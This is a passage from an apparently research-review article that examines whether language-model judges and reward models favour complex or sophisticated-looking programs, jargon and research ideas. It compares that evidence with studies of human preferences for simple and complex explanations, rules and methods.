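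The middle two rows of the table show what is missing. B could be calculated directly if we knew the judge's accuracy separately for pairs the more complex program won and pairs the simpler one won.

Even then, B would describe only a preference for complexity as measured by this score, which combines the model's architecture with the data pipeline and the code engineering. A judge might favor large neural networks and penalize messy code, and the two preferences could cancel out. Measuring a preference for large networks would require repeating the calculation with the architecture score alone. Opposite biases on different kinds of task could also cancel out.

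Zheng and colleagues also describe two pairs in which the judge rejected the more sophisticated program. One pair came from the question-and-answer task, where the judge preferred LightGBM to a deep network. The other came from a task to mark salt deposits in seismic images of 101 by 101 pixels. One program used a Vision Transformer, which needed images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the other used a U-Net, a standard network for labelling each pixel of an image. The judge chose the U-Net on the grounds that enlarging the images would distort fine detail.

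That is a sensible argument about data fit, and it shows that a judge can reject an impressive design. But two chosen examples can't show how often that happens. DeepSeek was right in only 54.3% of pairs across the whole salt task.

### Tasks where the judges did worse than guessing

Both judges scored below 50% on five of the 26 tasks. One of these, about toxic comments, has only ten pairs. The others are:

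| Task | Programs | Pairs | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Playground: predict the type of forest from map data | 24 | 275 | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| PetFinder: predict the popularity of pet photos | 30 | 239 | 43.9% | 46.6% |
| Tweet Sentiment: find the words that express a tweet's sentiment | 21 | 210 | 45.7% | 44.6% |
| Whale Challenge: identify right whales | 24 | 275 | 48.0% | 47.3% |

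Tabular Playground has the lowest accuracies. Seventeen of its programs are neural networks and the other seven use LightGBM, so 119 pairs compare a network with a LightGBM program. The remaining pairs, about 156, compare two programs from the same family.

DeepSeek was right in about 106 of the 275 pairs. If it was right in half of the 156 same-family pairs, or 78, then it was right in only 28 of the 119 mixed pairs, or 24%. That would mean it usually preferred the wrong family.

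DeepSeek could have wrongly favoured either family. It may have shown complexity bias by overrating the networks, most of which had an elaborate design with several branches, when LightGBM usually won. Or perhaps the networks usually won and DeepSeek followed the common advice to use boosted trees for tabular data. That would be a bias towards simplicity, which the instruction not to favour complexity could have encouraged.

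Accuracy on the whole task cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment could. Zheng and colleagues have released their code and dataset, so a researcher could run a judge on the 119 mixed pairs again and count how often it wrongly picks each family. The original study used an average of about 4,300 tokens, or word fragments, per pair, so the experiment would take about half a million tokens, which is very little for a language model.

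The low accuracy might also be bad luck. If DeepSeek ranks the 24 programs consistently, but by features that happen not to matter for this task, the same formula as before gives an average accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. DeepSeek's 38.7% is only about one and a half standard deviations below that average. GPT-5.1's low score adds less support than it seems to, because it judged the same programs and may have relied on the same features. Accuracy on the other three tasks is closer to 50%, so it is even easier to explain by luck.

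PetFinder and Tweet Sentiment would still be useful for studying complexity bias. In PetFinder, 27 of the 30 programs use LightGBM, so most pairs differ in their features and settings rather than their model family. In Tweet Sentiment, 100 of the 210 pairs compare a program based on RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, with one that adds a recurrent layer, which reads the text in sequence. If a judge usually picks the version with the extra layer, it is easy to check whether the layer helped.

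The results show more clearly that the judges had little skill on some tasks where trees compete with networks. Three of these tasks are Tabular Playground, predicting taxi fares, and predicting the time until a volcano erupts. Over their 1,917 pairs, DeepSeek was right 47% of the time and GPT-5.1 about 50%. The judges did better on another task of this kind, predicting the air pressure in a ventilator, where ten of the 50 programs used boosted trees. DeepSeek was right in 67.0% of those pairs and GPT-5.1 in 59.0%.

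### Pairs of research ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the direction of a judge's errors. The study used pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two techniques for bypassing a language model's safety training. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, so researchers had usually tested them under the same conditions. The judge read a summary of each method without its results and predicted which had won on more of the benchmarks.

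The test set contained 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after June 1, 2024, the cut-off date of the judge's training data. Student annotators checked the pairs against the original papers in four rounds. They found 11% mislabelled in the first round and 2.5% in the last.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, even with a tool that searched for related papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs, it reached 77.0%. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs raised its accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which suggests the training pairs did not contain an easy shortcut. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), fine-tuning also helped, and small trained models matched or beat frontier models.

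Wen and colleagues asked the untrained models about each pair twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if a model's two choices differed. Random guessing would score only 25% under this rule, so an accuracy of 51.9% shows some ability, although not enough to be of much use. The paper nevertheless describes the models as no better than random guessing.

#### The comparison with experts

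Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 natural language processing researchers. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each on average. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the fine-tuned system. With so few pairs, a difference of seven could be partly luck. When Wen and colleagues used only the best-performing expert on each topic, the experts got 27 right, but this overstates their accuracy because they were chosen by their results on the same pairs.

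Wen and colleagues picked out pairs in which the more mathematically complex method had lost, and report that the complexity often misled the experts but not the system. Every error on such pairs is a choice of the more complex method, so anyone who makes mistakes, for whatever reason, will look biased towards complexity.

#### Testing the trained judge for shortcuts

Wen and colleagues compared the trained judge's accuracy in both directions, starting with three possible shortcuts that they thought might also mislead people. The judge's accuracy did not depend much on which method was newer, but the judge slightly favoured methods with longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the summaries of losing methods made little difference.

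Wen and colleagues then had a language model propose further shortcuts by comparing small samples of methods that the system had preferred with samples it had rejected. For each proposed feature, a language model sorted the test pairs by whether the winning method had more of that feature. The researchers kept the 289 proposals for which the winner had more of the feature in 25% to 75% of pairs. They flagged a feature if the system's accuracy fell below 62% on pairs where the winner did not have more of it.

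The results depended on the kind of complexity. General complexity and specialization for a particular task were among the 34 flagged features, but mathematical complexity was not. The system was right in 79.7% of pairs when the winner used more advanced mathematics and in 73.8% when it did not. It was right in 81.2% of pairs when the winner focused on new model architectures and in 73.5% when it did not.

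Wen and colleagues call the remaining bias slight and say it may be justified, because failing methods are harder to recognize when they are complicated. In their paper's summary, they make the stronger claim that the system does not exploit superficial features such as an idea's complexity. That claim is too strong given the flagged result, at least if it means that complexity has no effect on the system's accuracy.

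The flagged result is also weaker evidence of complexity bias than it first appears. On average, the system was right in 82.1% of pairs when the winner had more of a flagged feature and in 61.3% when it did not. Overall accuracy was near 77%, so the winner must have had more of the feature in about three quarters of pairs.

If general complexity was typical of the flagged features, the more complex method would win 75 of 100 pairs, and the system would pick it in about 62 of those. The simpler method would win the other 25, and the system would wrongly pick the more complex one in about 10. In total, the system would pick the more complex method about 71 times, fewer than the 75 times that method wins, so B would be about −0.04. By this measure, the system picks complex methods slightly too rarely, even though its error rate is much higher when the simpler method wins.

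This estimate is rough because it uses averages over all the flagged features, and because the pairs in which the winner was not more complex include some in which neither method was more complex. The high share of complex winners is still plausible, since papers usually compare a new method with older and often simpler ones. Among the agent-written programs in Zheng and colleagues' collection, though, the more complex of two programs won only about half the time. A judge that learned from published papers to favour complex methods could wrongly pick the more complex one much more often when comparing such programs.

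Wen and colleagues tested their system on a set of unpublished ideas for prompting language models. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea, and the system had to predict whether each would beat its baseline. The system was right for 21 of 33 (63.6%), well below its accuracy on published methods, although 33 comparisons are too few to measure the drop precisely.

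## Are language-model judges swayed by code or text that only looks sophisticated?

Real complexity can improve a program, so some researchers test judges by changing only how a program or text looks and asking for a new verdict. Any consistent change in the verdict must come from the appearance. In these experiments, appearance does affect verdicts, but some judges treat elaborate-looking programs more favorably and others less favorably.

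### Functions that never run

The most direct test is in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, which used 200 beginners' problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site, in each of five languages. Each problem had two human-written programs, one correct and one that gave wrong answers. The judge received the problem and one program, reasoned about it, and classified the program as correct or incorrect.

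The researchers then inserted a dummy function at the top of each program. The function came from a correct solution to another problem, so it looked like competent code, but the program never called it.

In Python, this made GPT-4o stricter. Its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 77.7% on correct programs and rose from 63.1% to 67.2% on incorrect ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient. Its accuracy rose from 79.7% to 81.6% on correct programs and fell from 63.5% to 56.8% on incorrect ones.

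Across all judges and languages, the accuracies changed by an average of 3.1 points, with no clear direction, though some judges were more consistent. The table shows how the share of programs each judge accepted changed, calculated from the published accuracies with correct and incorrect programs weighted equally.

| Judge | Average change in programs accepted (points) | Range over five languages |
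|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.7 | −5.6 to −0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.9 | −5.5 to +1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.1 | −2.0 to +1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.5 | −4.1 to +3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.0 | −2.0 to +5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +3.0 | +1.9 to +4.3 |

GPT-4o accepted fewer programs and Gemini accepted more in every language. One percentage point in a single language is four programs out of 400, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

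Adding more functions made Gemini more lenient still:

| Dummy functions | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% | 71.6% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% | 67.4% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% | 66.5% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% | 68.0% |

With eight functions, Gemini accepted more than half of the incorrect programs. Its overall accuracy fell by less than four points, because a lenient judge also accepts more of the correct programs. As with Zheng and colleagues' judges, accuracy alone would hide most of the bias.

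This longer test covered only Gemini and only Python. When a single dummy function was added to Python code, Gemini was the only one of the six judges to become more lenient. The other five became stricter, so we don't know whether eight functions would make them more lenient.

Other superficial changes had larger effects. Replacing variable names with 24 random letters made judges more lenient in 80% of cases, and Gemini's accuracy on incorrect Python programs fell from 63.5% to 51.8%. Adding the comment "correct code" raised the share of correct Python programs that Llama 3.1 70B accepted from 49.0% to 83.3%. A false comment about what the program did changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average. Claiming that a program is correct seems to sway judges more than making it look elaborate.

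### Newer judges of code

All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. No published study appears to have repeated the dummy-function test on models released in 2026. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) notes that models that reason before answering are better at judging code than models that don't, which is a good reason to measure the older effects again.

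Newer judges can still be far too strict or too lenient. In a test described in the same paper, twelve current models reviewed modules in Verilog, a chip-design language. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

The closest experiment from 2026 is *Bias in the Loop*, in which Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard asked judges to choose the better of two pieces of code. They left the code unchanged but added irrelevant cues to the prompt, including ones about length and authority. Several cues moved the judges towards whichever option the prompt favoured. For a GPT-based judge, the largest change came from a distracting cue, which lowered its accuracy in comparing software tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. The experiment doesn't show whether judges favour complex code.

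Some judges seem to penalize programs for leaving out code the task doesn't need. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* reports that Tong and Zhang (2024) found a judge was too strict on partially correct programs because it treated unnecessary error handling as required.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 13 language-model judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with those of real developers. In chats about code, the judges preferred longer explanations, while the developers preferred shorter ones. The answers also differed in substance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of appearance. It does show that a preference for longer explanations persisted in models newer than GPT-4o.

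Language-model judges can also err in the other direction, by favoring code that looks simpler. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of Python solutions that differed in commenting, modularity, readability or running time. It examined 20 pairs on which gpt-5-mini and at least one expert disagreed about running time. In some of these, the model chose an inefficient program because it looked simpler.

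A model's stated style preference is a poor guide to which code it will choose. Mokhova and colleagues had models choose between two style descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and separately between two programs written in those styles. For gpt-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the two choices agreed only 25% to 35% of the time in the basic set-up, compared with 50% for random choices. A judge may therefore pick complex solutions even if its stated preference is for simple ones.

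### Scores for research papers and ideas

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) analysed 99,277 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. Three ChatGPT models scored each article's quality from its title and abstract, and the researchers averaged the models' scores. They measured the complexity of the language mainly by its Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses words per sentence and syllables per word to estimate how much schooling a reader needs.

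ChatGPT's scores rose significantly with grade level in 23 of 34 fields, while expert scores did so in only nine. In a sample of 500 clinical medicine articles, the correlation with grade level was 0.329 for ChatGPT's scores and 0.124 for expert scores. Squaring these figures suggests that grade level accounts for about 11% of the variation in ChatGPT's ranking and 1.5% in the expert ranking.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers obtained the scores. Averaging several models' scores reduces random noise, which strengthens ChatGPT's correlations. For most articles, the expert score was only the average for the university department, which weakens the experts' correlations. The 500 medical articles had individual scores, but these were Thelwall's own estimates. Still, noise would not turn a positive correlation negative, and in six fields, including education and several humanities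 subjects, expert scores fell significantly as grade level rose.

The study also shows only a correlation. Better research may need more technical words, and Kousha and Thelwall did not rewrite any abstracts to test whether the scores would change.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, used a language model to rewrite 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers, producing 15 versions of each. Some versions were meant to change only the style, for example by adding detail, grand claims or confident language. Others removed the substance, introduced a logical flaw or added useful information. People checked 240 of the style rewrites and found that 92.5% kept the scientific substance.

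Six judges scored the versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. The main measure of style bias starts with the change in score from a plain version to a styled version and subtracts the change from the plain version to a neutral paraphrase. The plain version's score cancels out, which leaves

**style bias index = average of |score of styled version − score of paraphrase|.**

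The four general-purpose judges had an average index of 0.566 points. Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, the index measures how much scores change, not whether judges prefer the fancier version. Random variation between two scores also raises it. Clarity scores changed most, by 1.185 points, but wordy or inflated writing may really be less clear.

In a second measure, Ji and colleagues compared good ideas in plain language with weak ideas in persuasive language. The four judges scored the good idea higher in 55.4% of comparisons. Because a tie counts as a failure, 50% is not the chance level, and a judge that gave every idea the same score would get 0%. The average also includes Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model that succeeded in only 1% to 25% of comparisons, depending on the background literature it received. The other three judges averaged 70%. Persuasive language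 may well have misled them at times, but the published averages do not separate those errors from ties.

Style also affected which ideas would have been selected. Rewriting changed 4.6% of the membership of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30.

### Jargon and length in preference models

The clearest measurements of jargon's effect come from models that predict which answers people will like, including the reward models developers use to train chatbots. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon. In one pair, a plain answer about exercise and blood pressure was rewritten to use the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis".

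To make each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both answers were therefore rewrites, so any flaws that rewriting introduces should affect both. Three people then judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

| Feature | Reward models chose the answer with more of it | People chose the answer with more of it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
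| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | +26.4 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | +26.6 |

The last column is B, the bias measure from earlier, in percentage points, if we treat the human judges' majority choice as the right answer. The reward models overrated jargon about as much as length, even though they chose the jargon-heavy answer slightly less than half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models are more similar than reward models to the judges that compare machine-learning programs. Their judgments differed most from people's on length and vagueness (many broad claims with little detail), so the strong result for jargon applies mainly to reward models.

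### Which effects survive when length is controlled?

Sophisticated text is often longer, so a judge that seems to favor sophistication may only favor length. The best evidence for an effect beyond length comes from jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues aimed to keep the two answers in each jargon pair at roughly equal length, and judges still favored jargon more than people did. However, the control was loose, because their instructions to GPT-4o for adding and removing jargon did not mention length.

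The results for abstracts support the same conclusion. In clinical medicine, ChatGPT's scores rose with grade level but fell with word count (correlation −0.311). A preference for long abstracts cannot explain both trends. But Kousha and Thelwall did not estimate the effect of grade level among abstracts of equal length, and the format of an abstract might explain both correlations. Medical journals often require separate headings for aims, methods and results in abstracts, which could make them longer while keeping their sentences short.

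No experiment has yet shown that structural complexity in code sways judges independently of length, because the dummy-function experiment did not control for length. Adding eight dummy functions increased the average correct Python program from 327 to 1,938 characters, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of length. A better test would compare a dummy function with equally long but trivial padding.

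Random variable names add length without adding structure. Gemini became stricter when the names had one letter and more lenient when they had two or more, and the effect grew with name length. Two random letters are shorter than a descriptive name such as "total_sum", so added length probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Why might models favour sophisticated-looking work?

One proposed cause of the bias toward jargon is the human preference data used in training. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, people chose the jargon-heavy answer only 20.9% of the time.

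The difference probably arises because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise or useful detail. A model trained on people's choices between such answers may learn to reward the jargon itself. Across the study's five features, the average correlation with the model's choices in the controlled pairs was +0.36, while the average correlation with people's choices was −0.12.

When the researchers retrained the reward models with added examples in which the rejected answer contained extra jargon, the models chose jargon 25.8 points less often (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 39.1). Training examples can therefore change the preference. This is some evidence that the original labels caused it, but not proof, because new examples could also correct a preference that came from somewhere else.

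Models may also learn from published writing that complexity is a sign of quality or effort. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex writing was associated with better peer-review outcomes in papers written by people, but with worse outcomes in papers written with help from a language model. Complex prose may once have been a useful sign of effort, and a judge trained on older papers could keep rewarding it even when it takes little effort to produce.

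The evidence for that link is indirect, because the paper does not test what judges learned. Citation data are mixed. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study of 4.3 million papers in which more complex abstracts received more citations, but the correlation was usually negative in their own data. They also suggest that models may have seen many poor, plainly written manuscripts, but have no direct evidence of this.

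Judges may be confused by sophisticated-looking code rather than impressed by it. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* suggests that long random names may look abstract or sophisticated to a judge. But in one of the paper's examples, the judge's reasoning about the program went wrong after the names changed, so it may have accepted the program because it could no longer follow the code well enough to find the bug. The paper also suggests that a dummy function can make a program look incoherent, which might explain why some judges became stricter.

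### Does this apply to predicting a model's score?

These experiments make it plausible that appearance affects judges of machine-learning programs, but the effect sizes do not apply directly, because a judge of correctness assesses one program while a judge in a machine-learning agent usually compares two. If both look equally elaborate, leniency towards elaborate code would help both and might not change the choice.

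The amount of added code also matters. In the Python experiment, a single dummy function added about 220 characters to programs that averaged about 350. Programs that prepare data and train a model are usually much longer, so one unused function would be a much smaller share of the code.

An agent's candidates may also differ less in appearance than programs by different people, because one language model often writes them all and is likely to use similar names, comments and layout. The remaining differences are more often substantive, such as an extra network layer or another model in an ensemble. A judge could overrate such additions even if unused code does not affect its ratings, and the experiments on appearance do not test for that.

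It is also unclear how much it helps to warn judges in the prompt, as Zheng and colleagues did. When Ji and colleagues asked judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, the style bias index barely changed, from 0.566 to 0.581. But Zhao and colleagues found that prompt cues can strongly influence judges, so a warning against complexity might also make a judge favour simple programs too much.

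## Do people favour complex models too?

Zheng and colleagues describe complexity bias as a human error that their judge did not make, though they base this on a single pair of programs. If people have the bias, language models could have learned it from human writing and ratings.

Many experiments test how people respond to simplicity and complexity, but few ask them to predict a score. Most ask whether people like something or find it plausible, and those answers can differ from their predictions. A data scientist might enjoy building a transformer and think its design makes sense for the task, yet still predict that LightGBM will score higher because there are only 5,500 examples. B, the measure of complexity bias used so far, depends only on the prediction.

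### Explanations with one cause or two

When people explain events, they usually prefer fewer causes. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) found that people judged simpler explanations better and more likely to be true. In simulated medical diagnoses, participants preferred a complex explanation to a simple one only if its prior probability was at least four times as high. This is a bias towards simplicity, because a complex explanation that was twice as probable would already have been the better choice.

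Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that people also have a rule of thumb that favours complexity. In their account, people assume that a simple explanation is more probable before they see the evidence, but that a complex one fits the evidence better.

Both assumptions can be correct. Suppose a plane crashed either because its landing system failed, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or because its wings and engine failed at the same time, which has a probability of 1 in a million. If either would certainly cause a crash, the landing system is 1,000 times as likely to be the cause. Now suppose black smoke also came from the engine. If a failed landing system would produce both the smoke and the crash once in 10,000 cases, and the double failure always would, the double failure is ten times as likely to be the cause.

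Johnson and colleagues tested the two rules with invented diseases in elves. An elf's two symptoms could both come from one disease, or each could come from a separate disease. Participants received no probabilities and answered on a scale from −5 (one disease) to +5 (two diseases). One group was asked which kind of elf they would be more likely to meet and averaged −2.19, towards the single disease. Another group was asked which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms and averaged +1.41, towards the two diseases.

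Participants in a further experiment still favoured simpler explanations when choosing the most satisfying one. Their scores averaged −3.81 when the diseases always caused their symptoms, and between −2.48 and −3.00 when the diseases only sometimes caused them.

Fitting a curve to points on a graph is closer to choosing a machine-learning model, and here people err towards complexity. In *Simplicity and goodness-of-fit in explanation*, Johnson, Jin and Keil (2014) report that laypeople in three experiments tended to choose more complex curves than statistical theory recommends. Participants also believed that the more complex curves passed closer to the points, even when the actual fit was the same.

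A more flexible curve can usually fit the points more closely, so the belief is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it encourages overfitting. Machine-learning specialists learn about overfitting early in their training, so they may choose overly complex curves less often than laypeople do.

People also seem to like simple ways of getting things done. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* reports on seven experiments by Friedman and colleagues, in which 2,820 participants compared simple and complex methods of producing an outcome. Without statistics on the methods' reliability, participants found the simple ones more appealing. But the experiments measured appeal, and a person who likes a simple method may still expect a complex one to work better.

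### Longer and shorter rules

Some machine-learning programs produce rules that people can read, such as "if a mushroom smells foul, it is poisonous". Researchers often assume that people find shorter rules more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) tested this by asking online workers which of two rules was more plausible.

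Each pair had a short rule and a long one that applied to a similar number of cases. In most pairs the two rules were also about equally accurate, but the workers did not see the accuracies. In one pair, one rule classed a mushroom as edible by its odour alone, and the other used its gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore colour.

The table shows the correlation between a rule's extra length and the workers' preference for it, based on 1,002 judgements. A positive number means the workers tended to prefer longer rules.

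| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Correlation | Correlation after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 | not reported |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Workers clearly preferred longer rules about cities and mushrooms, and had no clear preference on the other two subjects.

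The last column comes from a second experiment, which tested whether workers had misunderstood "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that an extra condition makes it apply to more cases, when it makes it apply to fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues added test questions that people could answer correctly only if they read "and" as requiring both conditions. The preference for longer rules then disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. The new questions also raised the share of workers who failed the entry quiz from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the remaining workers may have been more careful in other ways.

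A third experiment is more relevant to overfitting. This time the workers saw how often each rule was right and how many cases it applied to. One rule predicted that English-language films would have bad ratings, and it was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. A longer rule covered only English-language films released in 2010 and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. With only 55 films, a one-point lead is almost no evidence that the longer rule is more accurate.

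Over 32 pairs of rules about films, the workers' preferences correlated with accuracy (0.24) but showed no clear relation to the number of cases each rule applied to. Longer rules usually apply to fewer cases, so they are more likely to look accurate by chance. People who ignore the number of cases will therefore tend to choose overfitted rules, even if they have no preference for complexity.

Earlier studies found conflicting results on whether people prefer larger models, perhaps because the participants' knowledge of the subject varied. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand when the data were about labour, a subject they were expected to know well, but found smaller models easier when the data were about contact lenses. In a study by Kononenko (1993), medical experts rejected a decision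 tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that listed the weight of every attribute. The participants in these studies were not asked which model would predict new cases better.

### Does expertise help?

Expertise can protect people from being impressed by meaningless complexity. In *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), 200 people with postgraduate degrees rated the quality of the research described in two published abstracts, one about food sharing and one about job seekers with criminal records. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

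The meaningless equation raised ratings by an average of 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those in other fields such as education. Among the 69 people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, the average effect was −1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +3.

The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suggests that subject knowledge matters more than experience of reading research, and cites an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues (2008) in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

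A nonsense equation would therefore probably not impress machine-learning specialists. They might still overrate an extra attention layer, because it changes what a model can learn, and knowing how attention works is not enough to tell whether the layer will help on a particular dataset.

### Do reviewers reward complicated writing?

In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Jiabin Zheng (2026) analysed 124,615 human reviews of 32,638 papers submitted between 2018 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. (This Zheng is not the lead author of the central study on judges.) The main measure was how much an abstract relied on words of three or more syllables, excluding the field's technical terms.

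The link between long words and scores could change because the reviewers changed or because the papers did. Zheng compared the human reviews with 81,850 reviews that one family of language models wrote in early 2025, using the same prompt for papers from every year. Because the models and prompt stayed the same, a change only in the human scores would suggest that the human reviewers had changed.

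The table shows, in standard deviations of the score, how much higher abstracts at the 90th percentile of each feature scored than those at the median.

| Feature of the abstract | People, 2018–2020 | People, 2023–2025 | Language model, 2018–2020 papers | Language model, 2023–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long general words | +0.075 | +0.002 | +0.109 | +0.094 |
| Technical jargon | +0.071 | +0.002 | +0.015 | +0.019 |
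| Variation in sentence length | +0.045 | +0.052 | −0.020 | −0.001 |

Human reviewers used to give slightly higher scores to papers with long words and jargon, but by 2023–2025 this link had almost vanished. The language model still gave higher scores to papers with long words. Zheng suggests that reviewers stopped treating elaborate prose as a sign of quality once chatbots made it easy to produce. The timing only weakly supports this explanation, because the link among human reviewers was already close to zero in 2020 and then partly recovered by 2022.

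Zheng also warns that a language-model judge calibrated to past human scores will inherit the preferences of that period. This could explain why the language model still favours long words. But reviewers in 2018–2020 also favoured jargon and varied sentence lengths. If the model had simply copied them, it should have done the same, yet its scores had no clear link to either.

All these effects are small. In 2018, the measured features of the abstracts together explained only about 2% of the variation in human scores. The effects are also only correlations, so papers with longer words may have been better in other ways. And the study measured the complexity of the wording, which can be high even when the method is very simple.

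### Simple methods that researchers overlooked

In published work, researchers have sometimes credited complex methods with progress those methods had not made. The best-documented case is recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or songs based on what people have liked before. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 and could reproduce the results of only seven.

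They then compared these seven neural networks with simple methods, most of which had been known for years. One recommends items similar to those a person already likes, where two items count as similar if the same people liked both. The researchers tried 35 settings for each simple method and gave each network the best settings reported in its original paper. Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks.

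On one dataset, a network called CMN placed an item the user had chosen among its top five suggestions 42% of the time, while recommending the most popular items to everyone did so 54% of the time. Another network, NeuMF, clearly beat the simplest methods on a set of film ratings but lost to a well-tuned linear model. Later papers still used NeuMF as their baseline. The seventh network, Mult-VAE, was 10% to 20% better than the best simple method, but its lead over the linear model was at most 5% and disappeared on some measures.

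A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

These results show that researchers overestimated complex methods, but not that complexity was the reason. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues mainly blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers chose weak competitors or did not tune them properly. In two of the papers, the researchers also used the test data to decide how long to train their own network. Such practices can make any new method look good, and similar problems existed before neural networks became popular. Since the audit covered only neural methods, it can't show whether new simple methods would have received more scrutiny.

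Reviewers saw results in which the complex method had performed better, so they could believe it was better without being biased. A language model trained on the same papers could also learn that complex methods usually perform better, without inheriting a human preference for complexity.

### Asking experts to predict the scores

No published study appears to have asked experts to choose between the same pairs of programs as the language models and recorded which way the experts erred. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study made predictions about research ideas rather than programs, and the paper discusses complexity only for pairs in which the more complex method lost.

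The missing study would not need to be large. Researchers could draw pairs from Zheng and colleagues' released collection, give experts the same code and data reports that the judges received, and count how often the experts wrongly chose the more complex program and how often they wrongly chose the simpler one. If the experts were wrong about 40% of the time, 150 pairs would be enough to estimate B to within about 0.10. With each program used only once, the study would need 300 of the 895 programs.

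Wen and colleagues' experts needed nine minutes per pair. At that rate, judging each of the 150 pairs once would take about 23 hours, though complete programs would probably take longer to read. The language models would have to judge the same pairs. Researchers could also ask the experts which program they would rather have written, to see whether experts expect higher scores from the programs they prefer.

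## Does giving the judge facts about the dataset correct it?

A judge that sees only the code and a task description may not know how many examples there are or how skewed the targets are. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave their judges a data report, a written summary of dataset statistics and what they imply for modelling. The report raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 56.7% to 61.3%, a modest but probably real improvement. We can't tell whether the judge became less biased towards complexity, because the paper does not separate errors that favoured the more complex solution from errors that favoured the simpler one.

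### How to make a data report

First, GPT-5.1 writes a Python script that profiles the dataset. According to the prompt, the script should work out whether the data are tables, images, text or time series, and print statistics related to the task's difficulty. For very large datasets it should load a sample of at most 10,000 rows or 1,000 images, and it must not train any models.

The script then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and prints a log. A human expert passes or fails the log, mainly by checking it for runtime errors.

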